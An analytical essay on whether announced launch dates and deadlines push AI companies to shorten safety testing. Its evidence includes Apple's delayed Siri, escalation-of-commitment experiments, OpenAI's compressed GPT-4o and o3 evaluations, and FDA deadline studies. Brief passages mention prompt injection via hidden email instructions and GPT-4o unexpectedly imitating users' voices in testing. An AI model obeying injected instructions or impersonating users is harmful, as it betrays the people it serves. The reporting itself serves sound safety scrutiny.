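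Apple replied that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to Reuters' *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. No court has decided who is right. The lawsuit also covers Apple's compliance with an App Store order from a separate case brought by Epic Games. In July 2026 Judge Wise paused the shareholders' lawsuit until the Supreme Court rules in the Epic case, and she will review the lawsuit's status on February 2, 2027, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Apple Inc. (NASDAQ: AAPL) Securities Fraud Class Action*.

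Siri's share of the investors' loss is hard to estimate. Apple's shares rose by about 7% the day after the 2024 keynote. In the week after the company admitted the delay, they fell by about 11%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by about 2%. But investors were also worried about tariffs that month, and Apple makes most of its phones in China. If the delay accounted for even one percentage point of the fall, shareholders lost about $36 billion because of it, more than a hundred times the consumer settlement.

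Researchers can reduce this problem by studying many companies at once. In an event study, they estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day, given how the whole market moved, and subtract that from the actual movement. The remainder may still reflect unrelated news about that company, but most of this news should cancel out when they average the remainders across many companies.

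In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 companies that had announced that a promised product would be late. On average, the news reduced a company's market value by 5.25%. Companies in more competitive industries lost more, and diversified companies lost less.

This figure includes the ordinary cost of delay as well as the cost of breaking the promise. Some investors may also have taken the delay as a sign of wider trouble in the company. Isolating the effect of the broken promise would have required a comparison with similar delays to unannounced products, which investors rarely hear about.

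In *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value: Don't Make Promises You Can't Keep* (2007), Alina Sorescu, Venkatesh Shankar and Tarun Kushwaha studied the benefits of announcing products early. They measured share returns around the announcement and over a longer period, again allowing for how the shares would normally have moved. In the short run, shares gained only when the company gave specific details of the product. Over the longer period, early announcements increased shareholder value on average, and more so when the company kept investors informed of its progress.

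So investors seem to value specific promises more, which fits the earlier finding by Prasad Mishra and Bhabra that investors reward announcements a company can't easily take back. The finding about regular updates is encouraging for testers who need more time, because a company that has kept investors informed might lose less from a delay than one that surprises them. The study did not test this for safety problems, though.

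These results carry over only loosely to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were private for almost all of the relevant period, so they had no public share price to fall the morning after a missed date. Investors mostly revalue a private company when it raises money, which may be months later. A three-week delay could be very expensive in the middle of funding negotiations, but might cost the company almost nothing if it ended well before the next round.

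Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, but they are large and diversified, so a late product should cost them a smaller percentage of their value. Alphabet's shares fell sharply after it demonstrated its chatbot Bard in 2023, but investors were reacting to a mistake in the demonstration, and the company had not delayed anything.

AI companies also release new models every few months, and customers can usually keep using the current model during a three-week delay. But these companies compete fiercely, and competition made delays costlier in Hendricks and Singhal's sample. A short delay to an AI model probably costs much less than 5% of a company's value, but nobody seems to have measured it.

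### Why Apple waited anyway

Apple told its staff that the delay was due to reliability. Willison, a software developer, thought that was reason enough, because a consumer product that fails between a fifth and a third of the time is unacceptable. Apple therefore had an ordinary commercial motive to wait, and there is no public evidence that its safety or security staff had asked for a delay.

Some outsiders suspected that security flaws also played a part. Willison wrote the day after the news that he had a hunch they did. An assistant that reads a user's email and can act inside apps might obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. Gruber also called the features "potentially dangerous" because of their access to personal data. The danger is real for any assistant of this kind, but neither writer claimed inside knowledge, and Apple has not given security as a reason.

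The case only partly fits the competition explanation. Apple was behind its rivals in AI, and the pension fund alleges that Apple made the 2024 announcement under mounting pressure from the market. But that pressure did not make Apple release the assistant early, though Walker thought rivals might have. Waiting may have been easier for Apple because people had many other reasons to buy an iPhone. A company whose only important product was the late one would have had less room to delay.

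Apple broke its promise and accepted the loss of money and credibility rather than ship an assistant that failed at least one time in five. The announcement may have had more influence on when Apple admitted the problem than on whether it shipped the assistant. *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn't deliver* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the advertisements ran for several months before Apple pulled them. During that time, Apple had a reason to hope that its engineers would catch up before it had to tell anyone.

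## Whether public promises distort judgment: research on escalation of commitment

Hoping that a product will be ready in time can change how people interpret evidence. An executive who has publicly promised a product may come to see a worrying test result as minor, and then launch because the product seems safe, regardless of the consequences of a delay.

In the earlier example, a company that had announced nothing was better off delaying if the probability of serious harm was above 2%. Suppose the testers put that probability at 5%, but the chief executive finds their report unconvincing and settles on 1%. The company then launches, even if it would lose nothing by breaking its announcement.

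Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for continuing or adding to a course of action after evidence that it is going badly. Most of their experiments involve investments that lose money, and few include a promise to the public, so the results apply to announcements only indirectly.

### Staw's experiment and attempts to repeat it

The best-known experiment is in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial head of a company with falling earnings. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to either its consumer products or its industrial products division.

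Half of the students chose the division themselves. The others read that another executive had already chosen. Everyone then saw the results for the next five years. In some versions the chosen division had kept losing money while the rejected one recovered, and in others the reverse had happened. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

Students who had picked a division themselves and then saw it fail gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the division chosen earlier an average of between $8 million and $10 million each. Responsibility made far more difference when the results were bad, as if the students were trying to rescue their own decision.

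Nobody can say what the right amount was, because further investment in a struggling division may be justified. Researchers therefore compare people who made the original decision with people who did not, and treat any extra spending by the first group as escalation.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (2012), ran close replications with students at a German university. In one experiment, students responsible for a failing division gave it €11.5 million of the €20 million available, while the others gave it €8.7 million. In another, the figures were €10.1 million and €7.7 million. But Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), found no such difference among 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to whichever division was doing better. FORRT's *Knee-deep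 in the big muddy*, a page in a catalog of replications, lists that failed replication and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students who chose a division also wrote a short justification of their choice. They saw no role for this step in the hypothesis and thought it might improve people's memory of the information. But it is the part of the experiment most like an announcement, because the students put their reasons on record. If the effect depends on that step, the failed replication is weaker evidence against the claim about announcements. It is equally possible that the effect is weaker than Staw found.

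### Why people keep going

Staw explained his result by self-justification. People who have made a bad choice want to show that it was a good one, and spending more money on it gives it another chance to succeed. This need doesn't depend on an audience, so a chief executive who had privately picked a December launch would feel it as much as one who had announced the date on stage. Self-justification alone therefore gives no reason to expect announced products to fare differently from unannounced ones.

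A sunk cost is money or effort that people have already spent and can't get back. It often affects what they do next, though it shouldn't. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) combined 20 experiments and found an effect that was large on average but varied a good deal. The effect can also appear with real rewards. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. People's general reluctance to give up what they own explained only about a third of this.

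An announcement adds to a company's sunk costs, since the company has to pay for the event and the advertising. For an AI company, though, this is probably little compared with the cost of training the model, which it would have paid anyway.

The effect of being close to finishing is hard to separate from the effect of sunk cost, because a project that has spent 90% of its budget is usually about 90% finished. Finishing may also be sensible, since the company pays only the last tenth of the cost to get the whole product. Safety tests tend to come late in development, so warnings arrive when people most want to finish. A public date a few weeks away may make the end seem even closer.

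The remaining explanation is that people want to save face. Changing course in front of an audience risks making them look foolish or unreliable, so a public announcement should strengthen this cause of escalation more than the others.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of research on these and other causes. One of the most powerful was a strong threat to the decision-maker's ego, which Sleesman and colleagues connected with the desire to save face and protect a reputation. An ego threat can also be private, as when someone fears discovering that they are bad at their job. Anticipated regret also mattered. But Sleesman and colleagues criticized researchers for studying projects and individual psychology "at the expense of social and structural factors". The evidence was therefore thinnest on the causes that an announcement is most likely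 to affect.

### Whether an audience makes people persist

Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, directly tested the role of an audience. They preregistered three online experiments and recruited 3,888 Americans, 2,620 of whom passed the comprehension checks. The experiments used a story about a chief executive who has finished 90% of a new product when a competitor launches a better one. The executive can spend the remaining money to finish the inferior product, or stop and accept the loss. In earlier studies with nearly identical stories, over 85% of people refused to invest when the company had not yet spent anything.

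In the first experiment, 429 people rated an executive who had either continued or stopped. They rated the one who continued higher for integrity and concern for others, but only slightly higher for ability, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second, 602 people each received a small sum of money and could send any part of it to a partner who had supposedly faced the executive's choice. The researchers tripled whatever people sent, so senders gained if the partner returned more than they had sent. People sent about 60% of their money to a partner who had continued and 47% to one who had stopped, a relative difference of 29% by the researchers' calculation.

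The third experiment tested whether people persist more when others are watching. This time 1,589 people made the choice themselves. Some read that their partner would see their choice and might send more or less money because of it, while the rest read that their partner would not see it. People who continued were slightly more trustworthy, returning 35% of the money compared with 31% for those who stopped.

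But being observed made almost no difference to the choice. The odds of continuing were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). If half the participants had continued in private, that interval would mean that between 46% and 57% continued in public. A large effect is unlikely for this kind of audience, but a modest one remains possible.

Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have learned long ago how others judge those who change course, and behave accordingly even when alone. If so, executives would worry about looking inconsistent before they had announced anything, and an announcement would add little to that worry.

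The experiment differs from a product announcement in two ways. First, the audience was a single stranger with a small amount of money. Second, the stranger saw the decision about whether to continue, but the story, as the researchers describe it, included no earlier promise to anyone. A company that announces a launch date makes its early decision public and may well make the later one in a closed meeting.

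Frederick Fox and Staw had found a stronger role for other people in *The Trapped Administrator* (1979). Their participants played administrators whose policy was going badly. Those with insecure jobs, and those who had pushed the policy through against resistance, committed more to it. The other people in this scenario could end the administrator's career, so they resemble a chief executive's board and investors more than an anonymous stranger does. But a job can be insecure without any public promise, so the experiment is better evidence about pressure from powerful people than about announcements.

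An audience may also affect some people more than others. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017), in *Pride before the fall*, asked students general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. The students then said how keen they were to keep investing €1,000 at a time in a company whose prospects worsened. By the third round, the expected return had dropped to €860. In the version with an audience, the students had met in small groups and expected to explain their decisions to them afterwards.

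Students who were more confident than their answers justified were keener to continue in that last round. In a second study, which used a different task and no audience, overconfident participants were if anything less keen. Ronay and colleagues then ran two more experiments that varied the audience. Across all four studies, which had 714 participants, overconfident people escalated more than others only when they expected to justify themselves in public.

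This could fit the small average effect that Dorison and colleagues found, if an audience mostly affects a minority of people. Chief executives may belong to that minority more often than most people, since overconfident people tend to emerge as leaders in small groups. The setup is also closer to an announcement, because the students knew from the start that they would have to defend their original investment. But the results come mainly from young Dutch students making hypothetical investments.

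The 29% figure suggests that keeping the date may be a reasonable choice rather than a mistaken one, because if customers and investors also trust people who stay the course, an executive who backs down loses some of that trust. In a dissertation on the same theme, Umphres (2020) reports that people also rated those who escalated as more competent, warm and confident, but only if there had been a prior investment. Without one, they preferred the person who declined. Both sets of participants were judging someone who might waste money, and they might have been much less impressed by an executive who kept a promise by releasing something dangerous.

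### How responsible people read a warning

In three experiments, Schultze and colleagues found no tendency for people responsible for a failing project to favor reading material that supported it. They traced psychologists' long-standing belief in this tendency mostly to a single flawed study from 1987.

In one study, 164 students learned that a division funded by either them or someone else was doing badly. They could then choose four of eight expert reports to read. Half of the reports favored more investment and half opposed it. Students who had funded the division themselves chose about as many reports opposing more investment as favoring it, and so did the other students.

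They then rated how credible and relevant each report was, and how competent its author seemed. As a neutral baseline, 20 other people had rated the same reports without making any investment. The ratings from students with no responsibility almost matched this baseline. Responsible students leaned toward the reports that favored more investment by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small shift accounted for about a third of the extra money they gave the division.

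A chief executive with the same bias might read the testers' report carefully, and even order a second one, but still find more faults in the first than an unbiased reader would. An outsider who later checked whether the company had followed its safety framework would find a complete review. The bias would show only in how much weight the executive gave each part of the review.

Another experiment suggests that people who have already committed to a project can still tell a good argument from a bad one, which is somewhat encouraging for testers. Schultze and colleagues gave 204 students two expert reports for further investment and two against, and varied how well the experts argued. Strong reports against investing reduced the sum that students gave by €1.9 million on average, compared with weak ones. This was nearly as much as the €2.3 million difference between responsible and uninvolved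 students. The researchers found no sign that strong reports had less effect on the responsible students.

That experiment also makes it less clear which group was biased. This time the responsible students' ratings were close to the baseline, and the uninvolved students leaned toward stopping. Schultze and colleagues think a slight difference in how the neutral raters scored the two kinds of report may explain this. If it doesn't, part of the gap between executives and outside reviewers may come from outsiders being too harsh on projects they have no stake in.

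The students were also reading about sales rather than safety. A tester's estimate that a chatbot will harm one user in a million is probably easier to doubt than a record of five years of losses, because the estimate depends on assumptions about users who don't exist yet. If so, a biased reader could dismiss it more easily.

### Whether launching or delaying looks like action

After bad news, people often feel they should do something. Feldman and Wong (2018) suggested that this might explain some escalation, because experimenters usually describe continuing as the act of making an investment (*When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*).

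Participants in the experiment played the manager of a project to hide planes from radar. The company had spent $5 million of the planned $10 million when a competitor launched a better design. In one version, the project would end unless the manager authorized more money, and in the other, it would continue unless the manager stopped it. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to continue.

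Across four experiments with 776 people, those who had to act in order to continue were more willing to continue, by 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37). If ratings are roughly normal, a random person from that group would be more willing than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. The versions also differed in whether the company had already approved the whole budget, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. Feldman and Wong used only the radar story and warn against strong conclusions.

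An announced date seems at first to make delay the active choice. Once customers expect a product in December, the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it. If executives see it this way, a bad test result should make them slightly more willing to delay than they would be if the launch needed a new decision, and the announcement would help the testers.

But people in the software industry speak of shipping a product as acting and of delaying it as waiting. To an executive who thinks this way, the active response to bad news is to fix what the team can in the time left and launch. Company rules can also make launching the active choice. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate has to approve a release, so launching requires a decision even after the company has announced a date.

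Feldman and Wong also tried a neutral version that did not label either choice as action. Of the 101 people who read it, 94 thought ending the project required action, and 79 thought it would continue if they did nothing. These readers were about as willing to continue as people who had to act to stop the project. If executives also see stopping as the action even without an announcement, announcing a date may do little to change that view. Any effect is modest at most, and its direction is uncertain.

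### From losing money to harming users

Schultze and colleagues accept that student samples and simple scenarios limit how far their results apply outside the laboratory, and they suggest repeating the experiments with managers or entrepreneurs. Studies of professional product developers are therefore a better guide to how executives decide than experiments in which students allocate imaginary budgets.

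In *Escalation of Commitment During New Product Development* (2002), Jeffrey Schmidt and Roger Calantone asked business people to review a failing new product at several stages. Those who had started the project were less likely to see that it was failing, and more willing to keep funding it, than those who had taken it over. Participants also persisted more with an innovative product than with an ordinary one, even though the forecasts were equally poor. This last finding may apply widely at AI companies, which would describe nearly everything they release as innovative.

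In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Eyal Biyalogorsky, William Boulding and Richard Staelin attribute escalation of commitment more to early optimism. People formed a favorable view of a new product and did not revise that view enough when bad news came. Those who had decided to continue also dismissed new information that pointed to failure, though Schultze and colleagues note that the study's design does not show whether this bias came before or after the decision.

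Early optimism could make announcements seem to affect judgment more than they do. An executive who is sure that a product will work has good reason to announce it early, and will also be slow to believe testers who report problems. A comparison of announced and unannounced products would then show that warnings had less effect on the announced ones, even if announcing them had changed nobody's mind. This is a version of the rival explanation that leaders' attitudes cause both the announcement and the hurry.

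The outcome of an earlier product may also matter. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), ran two experiments with 302 innovation managers, comparing those who had continued a project that failed with those who had dropped one that later proved promising. Having wrongly dropped a project made managers expect to regret dropping the next one. This expected regret increased escalation, but only among managers who think mainly about possible gains. An AI company that once held back a product and then watched a rival succeed with a similar one might therefore be harder to persuade to hold back the next, with or without an announcement.

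Nickel and colleagues also summarize two 2024 experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which people escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for goals others had assigned them, and least for goals they had inherited. If launch dates work like this, a chief executive who names a date on stage will have more trouble giving it up than the product manager who has to meet it.

Chief executives also hear less disagreement. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, Sleesman describes a study in which chief executives stuck with failing strategies partly because their managers were afraid to contradict them. Outside analysts made this worse by praising the executives as "bold" and "decisive". A product announcement invites that kind of praise before anyone outside the company can judge the product.

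In nearly all of this research, people keep wasting an organization's money after learning that a project will probably be unprofitable. A safety objection, however, can concern a product that will sell very well. Executives then have no commercial failure to rescue, which removes one reason for escalation, but the expected profit gives them another reason to go ahead. They might be more careful with other people's health than with a budget, or they might find the harm easier to ignore because it falls on someone else.

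One case from Sleesman's review suggests that danger to others doesn't prevent escalation. A hospital in England kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade, despite patients' complaints, rising death rates and outside investigations. Its culture was so optimistic that employees focused on good news and dismissed signs of failure. However, the hospital had not announced a product. Its managers also had mounting evidence of deaths, while an AI company's testers usually have only a forecast before launch.

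The choice in the experiments also differs from the one in most launch meetings. Participants decide whether to continue a project or abandon it, but a company that delays a launch by three weeks is still continuing the product and spending more on it. Apple missed its date for the new Siri and then worked on the assistant for another year and a half. It may well have continued partly because it was reluctant to abandon something it had promised. That would count as escalation, but it went together with a long delay.

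An executive who is attached to a product could accept a delay more easily than a cancellation, because a delay may save the product. Escalation would push toward an early release only if the executive also felt a need to prove that the date was right. On this reading, executives who have announced a product will resist an adviser who argues that it should not exist more strongly than testers who ask for more time to fix it.

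## How a fixed launch date shortens safety testing

Even an unbiased executive can respond only to the dangers that testers have had time to find. Testing usually comes last, because testers need something close to the finished product. If development runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time.

Suppose the company with the health feature planned ten weeks of development and four weeks of testing before its December launch. If development runs 30% over schedule and takes thirteen weeks, only one week is left for testing.

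An internal target can have the same effect, but announced dates should cause it more often because they cost more to move.

The earlier calculation took the testers' estimate of the risk as given. But that estimate depends on what the tests find, and a company that cuts them short loses some of that information before anyone knows what it would have shown. After only one week of testing, the testers may have no objection to raise, so the company can launch without overruling them.

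Companies can try to keep both the launch date and the tests by testing an unfinished version, using software to run more tests at once, or having an older version ready in case the new one fails. OpenAI has tried all of these, with mixed results.

### What a short test can miss

How much a lost week of testing matters depends on the fault. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one in 10,000 conversations, and testers can read 10,000 typical conversations a week. They have a 63% chance of seeing the fault in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. But if a program can recognize the dangerous answer, the company might run all 40,000 conversations overnight and lose almost nothing by testing for only one week.

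Software helps less with harms that develop slowly. Nobody can find out in a week what months of daily conversation with a chatbot will do to a lonely user. Drug companies have the same difficulty. Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues noted that most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 people has an 18% chance of including at least one case.

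Skilled testers also need time to think of things to try. OpenAI gave them up to six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and they did not discover dangerous abilities until two months in. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* attributes this account to an anonymous source in a Financial Times report. A one-week test might well have missed those abilities, though testers of later models would know to look for them from the start.

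A short test just before launch also leaves developers little time to fix any problems it reveals. A problem that would have been routine to fix in the first week of a four-week test can become a reason to delay the launch.

### The week of testing before GPT-4o

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. OpenAI had promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework.

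Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. The story relied on three anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

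A member of the OpenAI team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

The team had expected the problem. In April he and the company's leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

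OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A team member recalled that his colleagues concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough for testing. No public evidence shows that the rush let a catastrophic danger through. Many of the employees who were dismayed by the process had expected the model to pass. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model low risk in three of the four areas it tracked and medium risk in the fourth, persuasion.

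Because of the fallback plan, a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between releasing a dangerous model and missing its date. But the plan could protect users only from faults that testers found within the week and that the advisory group then recognized in the little time it had.

The Raine family's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. But the evaluations that OpenAI squeezed into one week tested for catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons. Another month of them probably wouldn't have revealed how the model would treat a suicidal teenager over many conversations. Catching that kind of harm would have required different tests as well as longer ones.

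The launch date appears to have been an internal target. The Post's account mentions no public promise, and OpenAI announced its May 13 event only three days beforehand. In that announcement, OpenAI promised updates to ChatGPT and GPT-4 but didn't name a new model. Testers had already been preparing for a tight schedule for weeks, so the announcement can't have caused the tight schedule.

The GPT-4o launch is therefore good evidence that a fixed date can shorten safety testing, but it provides no evidence that announcing the date shortens testing further. Competition may have influenced the choice of date, since Google opened its annual developer conference the day after the launch. OpenAI also seems to have rushed safety work before this launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who left the company in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety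 work done to meet shipping dates.

### The voice mode that missed its launch

At the same event, OpenAI's staff spoke with GPT-4o, which laughed, changed its tone and let them interrupt. The company said this new voice mode would reach some paying subscribers in the coming weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, many users expected it immediately, partly because OpenAI's communications had been confusing.

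In June OpenAI postponed the voice mode by a month. The company said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and preparing its computers to serve millions of people. A small group of subscribers got the voice mode at the end of July, and most others waited until the fall.

OpenAI had safety work to do on GPT-4o's voice mode. The GPT-4o System Card, published in August 2024, describes rare cases during testing in which the model unexpectedly began imitating the user's voice. This ability is unsettling, and it could help someone impersonate another person.

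OpenAI kept the private launch date for its text model, with a week of testing, and postponed the voice mode it had shown to the public. If announcements were the main source of pressure, one would expect the opposite. The delay shows that OpenAI could hold back a widely publicized feature while it did more safety work. The Decoder treats the delay as another sign of OpenAI's rush, which is also fair if the company demonstrated the feature too early.

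The comparison has limits. OpenAI had made only a vague promise about the voice mode, so a month's delay didn't clearly break it. The text model was already available, which gave the company most of the benefit of the launch. OpenAI also might have needed the extra month to prepare its computers even if the testers had found no problems.

OpenAI also withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, about a week after the demonstration. Listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said she had turned down an offer from Altman to voice ChatGPT, and her lawyers asked the company how it had made Sky. OpenAI replied that it had hired a different actor for the voice before approaching Johansson.

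The dispute over Sky was about a person's likeness, and more testing would not have settled it. Withdrawing the voice also took little away from ChatGPT, which had several others. The case mainly suggests that an outsider with lawyers and a large audience can get a quick response after a launch. OpenAI's own testers had complained before the launch and still got only a week for testing.

### From months of testing to days

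The extra time that Held promised doesn't seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to assess its newest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One of them, who knew about the testing of the forthcoming o3 model, said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a current tester said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

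OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster. That is plausible for tests that a program can run and score, but doing six months' work in five days would mean testing about 36 times as fast. The speedup needed could be smaller, because some of those six months may have been slack and a company can reuse tests it built for an earlier model.

OpenAI also seems to have dropped some of its slower safety tests. To learn what a determined criminal could do with a model, testers can fine-tune it, or train it further, on specialized material such as information about dangerous viruses. This takes custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a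 smaller relative of o3, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. This lets testing start before development ends, which protects the launch date, but the developers may change something important after the tests. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one the testers saw. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

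OpenAI publicly announced a rough release date for o3, which it had not done for GPT-4o. Altman presented the model in December 2024 and suggested that it would arrive early in the new year. In February he said OpenAI would not release it separately. On April 4 he reversed that decision and wrote that o3 would probably come out in "a couple of weeks". The Financial Times published its report a week later, and OpenAI released the model on April 16.

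The announcement may have made it harder to give testers another week, but the earlier changes of plan suggest that Altman didn't feel tightly bound by what he had said about o3. One tester instead blamed the rush on growing demand for the technology, and the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Several models also had short tests, which points to a general change of pace more than to one promise.

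By mid-2026, OpenAI's management was describing the pace in similar terms. In the memo announcing the merger of its safety and research teams, Mark Chen wrote that demands on safety kept increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence", and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, quotes the memo and criticizes OpenAI for reorganizing its staff when it could have slowed its releases.

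Chen's explanation applies even if a company never announces release dates, because testers have less time for each model when developers finish a new one every two months.

A delay also matters more when a company releases models more often. A three-week delay takes up about 6% of a model's time as the company's newest if that time would have been a year, but about a third if a better model will replace it after two months. On the other hand, a company with another model on the way can more easily skip one, which may partly explain why OpenAI was able to drop GPT-6.1 Astra.

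David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Over his time there, that is an average of one launch about every three and a half months.

An OpenAI safety leader resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed. He wanted AI companies to adopt safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought new rules and laws would not be enough because the problem was the company's culture.

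Robinson also criticized OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards as they emerge. A company that believes in this approach has a reason to test briefly even when no launch date is approaching, because it expects to learn more from real users. Its short tests would then be partly a result of this policy, so it might not test for longer even if it stopped announcing dates.

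OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the essay appeared. Robinson's complaint is therefore more that a company moving this fast will eventually miss something than that testers never stop a launch. That could be true with or without announcements, and his published criticisms concern pace and culture rather than promises to customers.

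### What deadlines did to drug approvals

The reports about OpenAI come mostly from unhappy employees and cover a handful of launches. Researchers have much better data on drug approvals in the United States, where regulators have worked to fixed deadlines since the early 1990s.

A 1992 law allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees. In return, the agency promised to review most applications within six months for priority drugs, which would improve significantly on existing treatments, and within twelve months for the rest. A 1997 law led it to shorten the twelve-month deadline to ten months.

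The deadlines clearly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, there was no peak in the sixth month. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak for those drugs moved with it.

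Whether the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of this in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They reported an odds ratio of 5.5 for withdrawals on safety grounds and 4.4 for new "black-box" warnings, the most severe kind on a drug's label. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline.)

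The FDA then found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. After the corrections, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had one of these severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. KFF Health News reported all of this in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

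The threefold difference is based on about 13 drugs with safety problems among those approved near a deadline and 11 among the rest. If the drugs approved near a deadline had been as safe as the others, about four of them would have had problems. The finding therefore depends on roughly nine additional drugs, so four or five missing warnings matter a great deal.

In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues re-examined the question using 337 drugs and adjusted for disease, novelty, priority status and the company's experience. They found an odds ratio of 3.27 for new black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Both estimates are very uncertain, since the reported standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

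Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happened at the end of the review, when the FDA settles what a drug's label will say about doses and dangers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA employees worried about rushing to finish labels and having too little time to consult outside advisers. The agency also held fewer advisory committee meetings about new drugs once it had deadlines. The researchers had not tested this explanation directly, but it is close to what happened with GPT-4o, when the Safety Advisory Group learned in advance that it would have little time.

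A regulator like the FDA might give in to a deadline because everyone can see when it misses one, and the penalty is certain and quick. The harm from a careless approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may take years to appear. An AI executive who has announced a launch date faces the same imbalance.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 study still contained clear errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and accounted for more of these differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was defending his employer, but he was also well placed to know its records.

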